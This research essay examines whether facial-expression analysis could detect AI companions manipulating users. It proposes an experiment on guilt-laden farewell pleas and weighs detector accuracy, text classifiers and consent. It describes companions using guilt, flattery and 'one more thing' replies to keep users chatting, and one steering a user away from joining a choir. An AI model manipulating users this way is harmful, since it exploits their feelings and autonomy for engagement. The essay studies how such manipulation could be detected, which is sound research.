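Küster and colleagues suggest that the weak link between faces and feelings may not matter for predicting which product someone will choose. A frown may help predict the choice whether it means displeasure or concentration. *Consumer Behaviour through the Eyes of Neurophysiological Measures*, a review, reports that activity in the smiling muscle can help predict purchases, and that one model based on facial muscles predicted people's intentions to buy with 78% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share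 of those people intended to buy.

A similar model might predict which users will stay after a companion asks them not to leave. That would be useful to a company, but it would not help identify manipulation. The model could correctly predict that two users will stay without showing that one feels guilty and the other wants to finish the story they were writing with the companion.

### Refusing to smile

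People who know someone is trying to persuade them can also control their faces. Lewinski, Fransen and Tan (2016), in *Embodied Resistance to Persuasion in Advertising*, propose that viewers can resist an amusing advertisement by not smiling at it. They reason that smiling strengthens amusement, which viewers take as a sign that they like the advertisement, and that this liking spreads to the brand. Suppressing the smile would weaken the process at its start. They also think people who watch together can help each other resist by copying each other's straight faces.

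The proposal depends on the idea that moving one's face changes what one feels. Psychologists still dispute this, and attempts to replicate a well-known experiment on it have had mixed results. But people may hold back a smile whether or not doing so protects them, which would make a still face ambiguous. A user bored by a companion's flattery and a user determined not to fall for it might both show no AU12.

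If Lewinski and colleagues are right, filming users could even weaken the influence that a researcher is trying to measure. A user who remembers the camera and keeps a straight face would enjoy the flattery less, and might be less swayed by it than in private.

People also have to notice manipulation to resist it. A user who sees through flattery may refuse to smile, but one who believes it has no reason to hold back, so the flattery would be working best on the user who looked happiest.

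## What experiment could link a facial response to a manipulative message?

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* compared pleas with a calm goodbye. Repeating that experiment while filming users' faces would not be enough to link a facial response to manipulation, because a plea such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" is more emotional than the calm goodbye and also presses the user to stay. Either difference could make users frown.

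### Separating emotion from pressure

A 2 × 2 design varies two things independently, which takes four messages. Here they are emotional intensity and pressure to stay.

| | No pressure | Pressure to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | "We talked about a lot tonight. Now go and get some rest." | "We talked about a lot tonight. Please don't go to bed yet." |
| Emotional | "I'll miss you so terribly tonight. Now go and get some rest." | "I'll miss you so terribly tonight. Please don't go to bed yet." |

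Each message has 12 words, and messages in the same row open with the same sentence. Only the emotional request to stay uses guilt. The calm request is hardly manipulative, since friends often ask each other to stay. The most useful comparison is therefore between the two emotional messages, which differ only in whether the companion lets the user go.

Suppose AU4 (brow lowerer) rises above its baseline by 0.05 after the calm goodbye, 0.10 after the calm request, 0.20 after the emotional goodbye and 0.35 after the plea. If researchers tested only the calm goodbye and the plea, they would find a difference of 0.30 and might attribute all of it to manipulation. Testing all four messages shows that emotion alone accounts for 0.15 and the request alone for 0.05. The remaining 0.10 comes from combining them.

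"I'll miss you so terribly" may put some pressure on the user by itself. Before the experiment, a separate group should rate how emotional each message is and how much it pressures the user, so that the researchers can rewrite any messages in which changing one also changes the other.

Emotional wording can also move a reader's brow without affecting the reader personally. In *Corrugator activity reflects integrated simulation and multifaceted evaluation when processing affective language*, Kloostra, Beulen and colleagues (2026) recorded activity in the frowning muscle of 60 students as they read stories. When a story described a likeable character with a word like "frustrated", muscle activity averaged 131% of its resting level, compared with 109% for words like "happy". Kloostra and colleagues think readers partly re-create the emotion they read about and partly react to whether the character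 deserves it.

A user might frown at "miss you so terribly" just because they understood the words. Both emotional messages include that sentence, so comparing them removes its effect, but their second sentences still differ. Another group could read the same messages as part of a stranger's chat. If these readers frowned just as much, the frown would probably come from the wording rather than from being asked to stay.

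### Sixteen evenings with a companion

Guilt may need some attachment, so the experiment should last longer than one chat. Each participant could talk to the same companion on 16 evenings and receive each of the four kinds of reply four times, in random order. On a given evening:

1. The participant reads a few neutral messages in the app, which provide a personal baseline.
2. They chat for ten minutes. The camera records them, but the chatbot does not receive the recording.
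3. They send a ready-made goodbye, so that differences in what they type can't affect their faces.
4. The app shows that the companion is typing for two seconds.
5. The first sentence of the reply appears, and the second follows two seconds later. The keyboard stays locked for another five seconds.
6. On a random half of the evenings, the participant rates how guilty, angry, curious, amused and pressured they feel.
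7. They can leave or keep chatting.

The two seconds of waiting serve as a second baseline, taken just before the reply. In *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova (2026) filmed 88 people who looked at pictures of dogs and decided how much to donate. Correcting for the moments before each picture brought FaceReader's scores closer to what people said they felt and strengthened the link between donations and the scores for valence and anger.

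Splitting the reply in two makes the timing clearer. Kloostra and colleagues similarly showed their key sentences piece by piece so that they could measure muscle activity from the moment the emotional word appeared. The split also provides a check, because the plea and the emotional goodbye are identical until the second sentence appears. Any earlier difference in facial response must be due to chance or a fault in the procedure.

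The researchers then have to choose a time window. *Does the Goal Matter?*, a study of how people mimic artificial characters, separates rapid reactions in the first second from more controlled ones between one and five seconds. It counts a movement only if it lasts at least three consecutive frames, or 100 milliseconds. The first second is too early to measure a reaction to text, because reading six words takes about a second and a half.

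Software may also detect expressions late. In *Read My Face* (Höfling, Gerdes and colleagues, 2020), 43 people looked at pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. EMG distinguished the kinds of picture within the first second, but FaceReader did so only from the third second. Measuring from one to five seconds after the second sentence appears would allow for both reading time and this delay. Locking the keyboard during that time would keep people from looking down to type.

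Participants give their ratings before they choose whether to leave, so that the choice can't influence the ratings. Only half the evenings include the questions, because being asked about guilt might change what someone does next. The app would then record how many messages the person sends, how long they stay and whether they open the app the next morning. De Freitas and colleagues paid participants for extra minutes but did not tell them beforehand, so that nobody would stay for the money. A new experiment should do the same.

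### A few action units, named in advance

FaceReader scores 20 action units. If a message affects none of them and a researcher tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Testing each unit in five one-second windows makes 100 tests, which would produce five false positives on average.

The researchers should therefore register a short list of action units before they collect any data. AU1 (inner brow raiser), AU4 and AU12 (lip corner puller) are reasonable choices. The combination of AU1 and AU4 is usually guessed to show sadness or guilt, and AU12 would capture a polite or amused smile. AU24 (lip pressor) would be another candidate if software detected it more reliably.

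Three tests still need a correction. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest. It divides 5% by the number of tests, so each unit needs *p* < 0.0167. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest *p* value with 0.05 ÷ 3, the next with 0.05 ÷ 2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first failure. If the three values were 0.012, 0.020 and 0.20, only the first result would pass under Bonferroni, but the first two would pass under Holm. The researchers can still look at the other 17 units, but they should treat anything they find there as an idea for the next experiment.

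Human coders should check a sample of the recordings, mainly because software is unreliable for AU4. Coding 100 five-second clips of each kind of reply would take about 56 hours, at 100 minutes of coding per minute of video. The coders should not know which message the participant was reading. *Structural neuroanatomy of human facial behaviors* used certified coders who were also unaware of the study's design and hypotheses.

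A separate laboratory group could wear EMG electrodes, which detect frowns far better than software does. But filming people while they wear electrodes doesn't work well. In Shepelenko and colleagues' experiment, FaceReader's sadness and anger scores were related to donations only among people without electrodes.

### Analysing repeated reactions

Sixteen reactions from one person are not equivalent to one reaction from each of 16 people, because someone who frowns easily will do so on many evenings. A multilevel model takes this into account:

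change in AU4 = average + emotion + pressure + (emotion × pressure) + person + topic + error

The first four terms describe the average reaction and how the two features of the message change it. The "person" term allows for some people frowning more than others, and the "topic" term allows for some topics causing more frowning than others. The model should also let the effect of pressure vary between people and between topics. Kloostra and colleagues used a similar model, and each of their participants read only one of the four versions of each story. The companion's messages could be tested in the same way, with four versions written for each topic and each participant reading one of them.

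Methodologists disagree about how many topics this requires. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that researchers should sample materials as carefully as people, and often need more of them. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations in which small effects took more than 100 items to detect, which would exhaust most participants. Simonsohn (2025) thinks, in *Stimulus Plots*, that five to ten can be more than enough if researchers choose them to rule out other explanations and check the result for each one.

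One of Simonsohn's examples is a study of when it is acceptable to reveal someone's secret. It used 20 pairs of stories, and only 11 pairs individually showed a significant effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself on purpose, and Simonsohn suspects that readers wanted to get him help rather than punish him. A companion's plea could similarly mislead researchers if, for example, the companion said it was afraid of the dark and users smiled at the idea.

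A sensible compromise is to write messages on 64 topics and show each person the messages for a random 16. This covers a wide range of pleas without tiring anyone. A plot of the results by topic would show whether a few odd messages produced the whole effect.

### How many people?

Assume that the plea raises guilt by half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.5) and that feelings and facial movement correlate at 0.3, the average that Durán and Fernández-Dols found for intensity. If the plea affects the face only through that feeling, the expected effect on the face is:

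*d* on the face = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

For an experiment in which each person sees one message, the number needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.68 ÷ 0.15² ≈ 700

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. If the software's reliability is 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in its scores reflects real movement, the observed effect shrinks to 0.15 × √0.7, or about 0.125. The experiment then needs about 1,000 people per group.

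A reliability of 0.7 is plausible for smiles but probably too high for frowns. *Facial Regulation During Dyadic Interaction* cites agreement of 0.73 between one program and human coders for joy, but says that their codes diverged for other expressions.

The other assumptions may be optimistic too. In the original farewell experiment, the needy reply's effects on behaviour were between *d* = 0.34 and 0.43 compared with a calm goodbye, rather than an equally emotional one. If the effect on guilt were only 0.25, the experiment would need four times as many people. The correlation between feeling and facial muscle activity matters just as much, and for single words Reisenzein and colleagues reported correlations of only about 0.10. With that figure, even with perfect software, *d* falls to 0.05 and each group needs about 6,300 people.

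An effect of about 0.15 is consistent with what FaceReader has measured elsewhere. Höfling and colleagues showed people unpleasant pictures, including some of mutilated bodies, but FaceReader's valence scores for these differed from those for neutral pictures by at most *d* = 0.14, which was not significant. With EMG, the difference was up to *d* = 0.56. To detect differences of these sizes within the same people, a researcher would need about 400 participants with FaceReader and 27 with EMG.

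Showing each person several messages sharply reduces the number of participants needed, because each person's reactions can be compared with each other. In the table, half the variation in single reactions is assumed to come from stable differences between people, which cancel out in this comparison, and the rest is assumed to average out over repeated messages.

| Messages each person sees | Total people, perfect software | Total people, reliability 0.7 |
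|---|---|---|
| One, of either kind | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| One of each kind | 350 | 500 |
| Four of each kind | 90 | 125 |
| Eight of each kind | 45 | 60 |

If none of the variation were stable, perhaps because subtracting the baseline had already removed it, the last three rows would need twice as many people. Those numbers also hold only if the plea affects everyone equally. If its effect varied between people with a standard deviation as large as its average, each of those rows would need about eight more people. A bigger worry is that a user may stop reacting after the third plea or guess what the experiment is about. Spreading the messages over 16 evenings makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

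In the proposed experiment, everyone would receive four pleas and four emotional goodbyes, so comparing the two would take about 125 people. Testing whether pressure has a larger effect in emotional messages than in calm ones would take about 250, assuming a difference of the same size. Correcting for testing three action units would raise that to about 330. If the software failed to track 15% of faces, as it did for Höfling and Alpers, the researchers would need to recruit about 400.

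These formulas ignore differences between topics, so they are only a starting point. Hsu and Sato chose their sample size by simulating many datasets based on an earlier experiment and running their planned analysis on each. Researchers could do the same with a pilot of perhaps 30 companion users.

### If the faces change

The researchers could conclude that pleas of this kind change people's facial expressions on average if AU4 rose more after pleas than after equally emotional goodbyes, human coders saw the same difference, and it appeared across most topics. They could draw this conclusion because the app assigned the messages at random. The result would be the first good evidence linking manipulative messages to action units.

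The result would not show that the influence was illegitimate, because a companion might also say "Please don't go to bed yet" to remind someone to take their medicine.

It also wouldn't show that the facial change, or the feeling behind it, kept anyone in the chat. The movement itself probably has little effect, since Coles (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Facial Feedback Literature*, found that facial expressions have small and variable effects on what people feel. More plausibly, a frown reflects guilt, and guilt makes people stay. Researchers would be tempted to test this with a mediation analysis, as in the farewell experiment. Here *a* would be the plea's effect on frowning, and *b* would be the link between frowning and staying.

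Randomly assigning the message prevents confounding in *a*, the message's effect on frowning, but not in *b*, the effect of frowning on how long users stay, because users aren't randomly assigned to frown. Suppose half the users are talkative and half are reserved. After a plea, 60% of the talkative users and 20% of the reserved users frown. Talkative users stay for three minutes and reserved users for one, whether or not they frown. Users who frown therefore stay for 2.5 minutes on average, and the others for about 1.7, a difference of 50 seconds. The analysis would attribute part of the plea's effect to frowning, even though frowning kept nobody in the chat.

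*Description, prediction and causation* describes the "mediation paradox" using a trial of parenting advice. Researchers can randomly assign the advice but not the brain activity that might explain its effect, so a personality trait could influence both brain activity and parenting.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, call the assumption that would make a mediation analysis valid "sequential ignorability". Here, it means that the messages must be as good as random, and so must the frowns among people who received the same message and had the same measured characteristics beforehand. Comparing each person with themselves on other evenings would control for stable traits such as talkativeness, but not for a bad day at work that made someone both frown more and want company.

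Because the assumption may be too strong, Imai and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain away the result. If a weak one would be enough, the researchers should not claim that the message influenced people through the feeling.

Researchers could also manipulate the facial response directly, for instance by asking some users to keep their faces still. But this takes effort and may distract users from the plea, so the effort or distraction, rather than the lack of expression, could change how long they stay. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) warns that even experiments that manipulate a mediator can't overcome some threats to inferences about mediation.

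### If the faces do not change

A null result is hard to interpret without the ratings and the behaviour.

| Reported feelings | Staying longer | Likely reading if action units do not change |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Yes | The plea worked, but the feeling did not show or the software missed it |
| Change | No | The plea upset people without keeping them |
| No change | Yes | Politeness or habit may have kept people, with little feeling |
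| No change | No | The plea failed, so the experiment says little about faces |

Human coding can help with the first row. If coders see frowns that the software did not report, the software is at fault. Hsu and Sato warn that insensitive software can produce null results, especially in groups whose expressions are already weak, and that researchers may then mistake a reduced reaction for no reaction. The experiment should include two extra evenings, one on which the companion ends with a good joke and one on which it ends with an insult. If the software detects smiles at the joke but no frowns at the insult, its failure to detect AU4 after a plea is very weak evidence that the person did not frown.

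Sample size also affects whether a result can count against the predicted effect of *d* = 0.125. Suppose the observed effect is *d* = 0.02. With 100 people per group, each seeing one message, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.30, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one twice as large as predicted. With 1,000 per group, the interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.11. This excludes 0.125, so the result would be evidence against the prediction, though a smaller effect could still exist.

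Opposite reactions can also cancel out. Some users may frown out of guilt at a plea while others find it funny and relax their brows, leaving the average unchanged. This explanation is easy to propose after the fact, so it needs its own test. In earlier experiments, Kloostra's group had found no difference in the frowning muscle's response to "happy" and "angry" when the character was immoral. They suspected that readers' frowns at the negative word were cancelling out their satisfaction that a bad person was suffering.

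In the 2026 experiment, the researchers had readers judge each character first to strengthen the satisfaction, and predicted that this would reverse the usual pattern. Readers still frowned more at the negative words (126% versus 115%). Anyone who suspects cancellation in the companion experiment should check whether some people consistently frown at the pleas while others consistently relax. If each person's reactions vary at random from one evening to the next, there is probably nothing to cancel.

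## Could a system tell when one particular user is being manipulated?

If the proposed experiment succeeded, researchers would know that pleas make users frown more on average. A system that warned users would have to judge one message from one person's reaction to it, which is harder.

### How many alarms would be right?

Sensitivity is the share of manipulative messages that set off an alarm, and specificity is the share of other messages that do not. Assume that a facial detector has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. The share of its alarms that are right also depends on the base rate, or how common manipulative messages are:

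share right = (0.7 × base rate) ÷ (0.7 × base rate + 0.1 × (1 − base rate))

The table applies this to 1,000 messages.

| Base rate | Manipulative messages flagged | Other messages flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 27% |
| 37% | 259 of 370 | 63 of 630 | 80% |

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found the 37% rate among replies to goodbyes on five apps, so the detector would do quite well at that moment. But many conversations don't include a goodbye. In the same paper, users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% in each of two other datasets. The rate in the rest of a conversation is unknown, and the 5% is an assumption.

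Some harms are much rarer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. This potential overlaps with manipulation but can exist without it. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. If manipulation were that rare, only about one alarm in 190 would be correct. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had at least moderate potential for some form of distortion. At that base rate, 38% of alarms would be correct.

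The assumed accuracy is also very generous. If facial scores follow bell curves, a sensitivity of 0.7 with a specificity of 0.9 requires manipulative messages to raise the average score by 1.8 standard deviations. The effect that seemed plausible for a guilt-laden plea was 0.15 standard deviations, at which a detector with the same specificity would catch about 13% of manipulative messages. At a base rate of 5%, about 6% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 5% of messages picked at random.

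### Alarms over a long conversation

Each honest message gives the detector another chance to be wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* honest messages is:

chance = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

If a detector wrongly flags 10% of honest replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 65% after 10 honest replies, 88% after 20 and more than 99% after 50. A user who receives 50 honest replies in an evening would get five false alarms on average, and would probably soon turn the detector off.

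Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem with text in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They counted a conversation as positive if any message triggered a classifier. This made false positives more likely in long conversations, so they ran another analysis that adjusted for this.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more manipulation. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in 50 honest messages to 5% would require a specificity of about 0.999. At that specificity, even the generous detector would catch only about 10% of manipulative messages.

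The system could instead count alarms over several weeks. If 5% of messages were manipulative, the generous detector would go off at 13% of messages, compared with 10% for an honest companion. About 840 messages would usually be enough to distinguish these rates. This works only if the system knows the false-alarm rate for this user. If glasses or a heavy brow raised that rate from 10% to 13%, an honest companion would produce the same count as a manipulative one.

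### Two failures that a perfect camera would share

Suppose a company has trained its AI companion to discourage plans that would reduce evening use. Priya, a user who does not know this, tells the companion that a colleague has invited her to join a choir on Thursdays. It replies that her voice is too special to disappear into a crowd, and that Thursday is its favourite evening because she tells it about her week. She laughs, thanks it and stays at home. Even with a perfect camera, the system would detect a broad smile, correctly classify her as pleased, and have no reason to raise an alarm.

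Evidence suggests that people often don't object to manipulative messages. In the farewell experiment, coders found a negative reaction in only 14.8% of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. If that were the true rate of displeasure, even a perfect sensor of displeasure would miss about 85% of those replies.

Users may prefer harmful conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of "thumbs up" ratings than the baseline. The ratings came only from people who chose to give feedback, but they suggest that a user's enjoyment of a conversation is poor evidence that it is safe.

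The system can also make the opposite error and flag a helpful message. Suppose Tom tells his companion that his chest has felt tight on the stairs all week, and asks for a breathing exercise. It replies that the cause could be his heart and that he should call a doctor now instead of chatting. His brows rise and draw together, and his lips press shut. The system correctly detects fear but wrongly flags the message as manipulative. If the company trained the companion to avoid these flags, it might give the next user with chest pain a breathing exercise instead of telling them to call a doctor.

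To tell the cases apart, the system would need information about whether the praise was sincere, whether the warning was true and what the company wanted. Better cameras would not help Priya or Tom, because the system has already identified their feelings correctly.

### What other evidence can establish

Other kinds of evidence can support some of the four inferences between a video and a verdict of manipulation, or make them unnecessary.

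| Evidence | Inference it helps with | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Facial video | Video to movement, and weakly movement to feeling | High: footage of a person at home |
| Hand-coding the companion's messages | Cause to verdict | None if researchers play the user, high if they read real chats |
| Automated classifiers on conversation logs | Cause to verdict | Considerable: software processes private chats, even if no person reads them |
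| Staying after a goodbye | Message to behaviour, without going through the face | Low: times and message counts |
| Self-report at the time | Movement to feeling, by asking directly | Low: the user decides what to reveal |
| Self-report later | Feeling to cause, and partly cause to verdict | Low to moderate: the user may have to recount private events |
| Experiments on the product | Feeling to cause, on average | Moderate: records from volunteers |

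**The companion's messages.** Reading what the companion wrote is the most direct way to look for manipulation. The farewell audit used GPT-4o to write the user's side, so it exposed no real user's conversation.

Automated judges of text face the same base-rate problem as cameras. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested whether language models could detect ten kinds of hidden influence, including emotional manipulation. Given a description of the kind to look for, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of clean replies. Without the description, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. If 5% of replies contained hidden influence, 32% of its alarms would be correct with the description and 18% without it. Without the description, the newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more cases. The test replies were short and openly manipulative,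 so subtle influence over a long conversation would probably be harder to detect.

A manipulative message may also have no effect. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people discussed an everyday question with a chatbot, which in most conditions had a hidden aim. For example, someone who felt lonely might talk to a chatbot that was trying to make them dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Of nine scores from existing text detectors, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far beliefs moved, and only weakly (0.14).

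Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each person's change from the conversation. The predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46, much better than the detectors' results. They were still of little use for one person, because the best model's predictions were off by 14 points on average, compared with about 16 for always predicting no change. Giving the models information about the person's background and personality made little consistent difference.

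The text detectors can still be useful, but these results mean that a system needs separate evidence of whether a message is manipulative and of how it affected the user. An attempt at manipulation can fail, and honest advice changes beliefs too.

**Conversation logs.** Companies can examine far more messages than human coders can. Phang and colleagues ran 25 classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. The classifiers looked for cues such as loneliness, dependence and the chatbot's use of pet names. Most of the heavy users in the study rarely triggered them, but a few people triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. People who called ChatGPT a friend in a survey also tended to trigger the classifiers more often, which suggests that the results are meaningful. But Phang and colleagues regard the results as descriptions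 of usage patterns, not precise judgements about individual conversations.

More than 95% of Sharma and colleagues' ratings fell within one level of the human label, but the scale had only four levels, and a rating of "moderate" could count as close when a person had chosen "mild". That margin of error is acceptable for estimating trends but risky for accusing a companion of manipulating a particular user.

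Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) point out in *COMPANIONSIM* that outside researchers usually can't use companies' systems for analysing logs. Instead, they generated 2,240 conversations in which a language model played both the user and the chatbot. Simulated conversations protect real users' privacy, but they can't show changes in a real user's feelings or behaviour. People who read the conversations liked and trusted the chatbots less when the chatbots behaved like companions. An outside reader may therefore dislike a message that the person in the conversation would have enjoyed.

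Whether a user stays after saying goodbye is easier to measure than a frown, and manipulation can affect it much more. In the farewell experiment, the "one more thing" reply increased the number of later messages by 1.31 standard deviations. But a user who stays may be curious, polite or still trying to leave, and one conversation doesn't show what that user would have done if the companion had replied with a calm goodbye.

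Self-reports miss influence that people haven't noticed, though people sometimes recognise it later. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages written by the AI and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". After the farewell experiment, a participant posted the chatbot's reply on Reddit, where other participants compared it to a possessive former partner. Such reports come from people who chose to speak up, and hindsight may affect them. A researcher could learn more by telling every user the purpose of a message and asking whether they would have responded differently had they known.

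A single user could volunteer for an experiment in which the app randomly answers some of their goodbyes calmly and others with "one more thing". If one person's evenings vary as much as different people did in the farewell experiment, about ten goodbyes of each kind would usually be enough to detect the effect on the number of messages. Detecting a facial effect of 0.15 standard deviations would take about 700 of each. Even then, the user would learn only that the tactic tends to work on them, not whether it worked on a particular evening.

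### Does combining signals help?

Combining signals usually improves emotion detection, but by less in realistic settings. D'Mello and Kory (2015), in *A Review and Meta-Analysis of Multimodal Affect Detection Systems*, compared 90 systems with the best single signal each one used. The combination did better in 85% of cases. The average improvement was 12.7% for acted emotions and 4.6% for natural ones.

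More recent tests use recordings that resemble a spoken conversation with a companion. *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (2025) describes 1,427 webcam videos in which 300 people answered questions designed to make some of them feel torn or hesitant. A user who wants to leave but keeps chatting may be in a similar state, though feeling torn or hesitant is not the same as being manipulated.

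Ryumina, Markitantov and colleagues trained software to recognise ambivalence or hesitancy in these videos (*Team RAS in 11th ABAW Competition*, 2026). The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for videos with and without that state. Random guessing would give about 50%.

| Signal | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole scene, including posture | 61.1% |
| Face | 62.7% |
| Voice | 69.7% |
| Transcript | 72.3% |
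| All four | 75.1% |

The full combination beat the transcript by about three percentage points, and by four on a separate set of test videos. Ryumina and colleagues did not report results for a version without the face, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the face. The experts who labelled the videos also used what people said as a cue, which may have favoured the transcript.

Gu, Luo and Guo (2026), in *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio–Text Cross-Attention*, scored 70.2% using voice and transcript without the face. Ryumina and colleagues scored higher with the transcript alone, so the design of the software can matter as much as the choice of signals. In Gu and colleagues' test, 75% of the system's alarms were correct, but their figures imply that 61% of the videos showed ambivalence or hesitancy. If only 5% of videos did and the error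 rates stayed the same, about 9% of the alarms would be correct.

*Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations with Identity-Based Transfer Learning* (2025) found that adding video to text and voice raised the accuracy of recognizing emotions in dialogue from 62.5% to 64.8% on one dataset and from 72.9% to 74.3% on another. The software may have sampled the wrong moments of the video, so better timing could increase the gain. *Multimodal Emotion Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization and VAD-Aware Audio Modeling* (2026) estimated how intensely people mimicked emotions, and found that text was the strongest single signal and video was a weak one.

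None of these systems looked for manipulation or used behaviour such as staying after a goodbye. A calculation gives a rough estimate of how much facial data could add. At a base rate of 5%, an alarm from GPT-4.1, given a description of what to look for, has a 32% chance of being right. If the generous facial detector also raised an alarm, and its errors were independent of GPT-4.1's, the chance would rise to 76%, or to only 37% with the more realistic facial effect of 0.15. But the errors are probably not independent, since a sad but honest message could trigger both detectors.

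A combined score could also make detection worse. The text judge might flag the companion's reply about the choir, but Priya's smile could pull the score back below the threshold. Separate reports of what the message is meant to do, how the user seems to feel and what the user does next would be safer.

### Where a camera could still add something

A camera might help choose moments for human review, where a false alarm takes a few minutes to read and doesn't lead to an accusation. If 5% of messages are manipulative and a reviewer has time to read 100, a random selection would include about five manipulative ones. Selecting messages with the generous facial detector would raise that to about 27, but the realistic one would raise it to only six. The text judge would raise it to about 32, and it doesn't require filming anyone.

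Facial coding would be most useful when the text looks harmless. A companion might write "You're doing it again" to a woman whose former husband used to say that before an argument. A judge that saw only the message would probably find nothing wrong with it. But a sudden change in her face could lead a reviewer to check what she had told the companion about her marriage. Researchers would have to test whether such cases are common enough to justify filming users.

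Some users can't easily describe their feelings, for example because of a disability that affects speech. For them, a camera might add evidence that a questionnaire can't. But conditions that make feelings hard to report can also change how a face moves, so the system would need a baseline for each person and help from someone who knows them well. No study seems to have tested this use directly with AI companions.

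A transcript leaves out more of a conversation when the companion is spoken or animated, because an avatar can sigh, look hurt or pause before saying goodbye. Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones, although people may use voice for different purposes. Recording the user's face could help show which sigh or look they reacted to. But the company can record the avatar's voice and movements without filming anyone, and in Ryumina and colleagues' test, the user's voice was more informative than the user's face.

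## What do consent and the law allow, and who else could use the signal?

A reviewer who wants to know why a woman's face changed at the line "You're doing it again" has to read what she told her AI companion about her marriage. She would therefore have to consent to sharing those conversations as well as to being filmed.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a useful standard for consent: it must be freely given, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A single "I agree" button would hardly meet this standard for filmed companion chats, because people may accept some uses and not others. Someone might let software score their face but not want the video stored, or might accept both but not want a stranger to read the conversation.

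In *Healthy and Happy?*, Hartmann, Rubeis and Primc (2024) use "emotional privacy" to mean the right to decide how far we share our emotions and with whom. They discuss sensor systems in the homes of people who need care. Some of these systems notify a caregiver or change the music when they detect a "negative" emotion. The residents rely on the same technology to live independently, so they could lose a good deal by refusing it.

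### Video, scores and other people in the room

The experiment proposed earlier would film about 400 people for ten minutes on each of 16 evenings, which comes to more than 1,000 hours of private conversation. Researchers don't need to keep most of it. OpenFace 3.0 runs on an ordinary computer, so a participant's own laptop could score the video, delete it and send only the scores.

But software scores AU4 (brow lowerer) too poorly for researchers to trust its scores without human coding. The coders need 400 five-second clips, or about 33 minutes of video. The app could choose the clips at random and ask participants to approve each one. Participants might withhold the clips in which they look most upset, so the researchers should report how many were withheld for each kind of message. Deleting the rest of the video also prevents anyone from rescoring it when better software appears.

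Facial action scores reveal less than video but are still sensitive. If a record that someone's brow lowered at 10:14 p.m. is stored with the chat log, anyone who reads both can see what may have upset them.

Participants also need to be able to stop the camera immediately and to delete a whole evening's recording later. If they do either more often after the companion's pleas than after calm goodbyes, the researchers have to accept losing the reactions they most need.

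A user's partner who walks into the camera's view has not consented to facial analysis. The app could pause whenever it detects a second face. But FaceReader failed to detect Black faces far more often than white ones in Taati and colleagues' test, so this safeguard might protect Black bystanders less.

If an online service relies on consent to process the data of a child under 16, the GDPR requires a parent to authorise the processing, although member states can lower the age to 13. A parent who gives permission may expect to see the conversation, which the teenager may have good reason to keep private. An experiment that deliberately sends people pleas meant to make them feel guilty should start with adults.

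Consent is hardest to judge when the user depends on the companion. If a company makes filming a condition of keeping the service, someone who would grieve for the companion can't easily refuse. The companion might also make the request itself, with a line such as "I wish I could see you smile." That is an emotional appeal, and could be an example of the manipulation the camera is supposed to detect. Researchers should therefore ask for consent outside the chat, and the companion should behave the same way whatever the user answers. Uğuz (2026), in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, argues that companies may profit most from the least emotionally resilient users. If so, companies have the most reason to seek consent from users who are least able to refuse.

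### How much to tell participants

Participants who know that researchers are looking for signs of manipulation may keep a straight face and read each message more suspiciously, so full disclosure could change both their expressions and how much the messages influence them. Filming secretly would avoid this. Namba and colleagues did so with students and asked permission afterwards, but secret filming is much harder to justify in someone's bedroom than in a laboratory.

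Researchers can disclose the camera and conceal only the hypothesis. A truthful consent form that doesn't mention manipulation might read: "We will film your face while you talk to a chatbot. Researchers wrote some of its replies. We will explain the full purpose at the end."

The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the study is valuable enough and no honest method would work. It rules out deceiving people about research that is likely to cause severe emotional distress. Researchers must also explain the deception afterwards and let participants withdraw their data. A study in which an AI companion says "Please don't go to bed yet" could probably meet these conditions, but one in which it threatens suicide could not.

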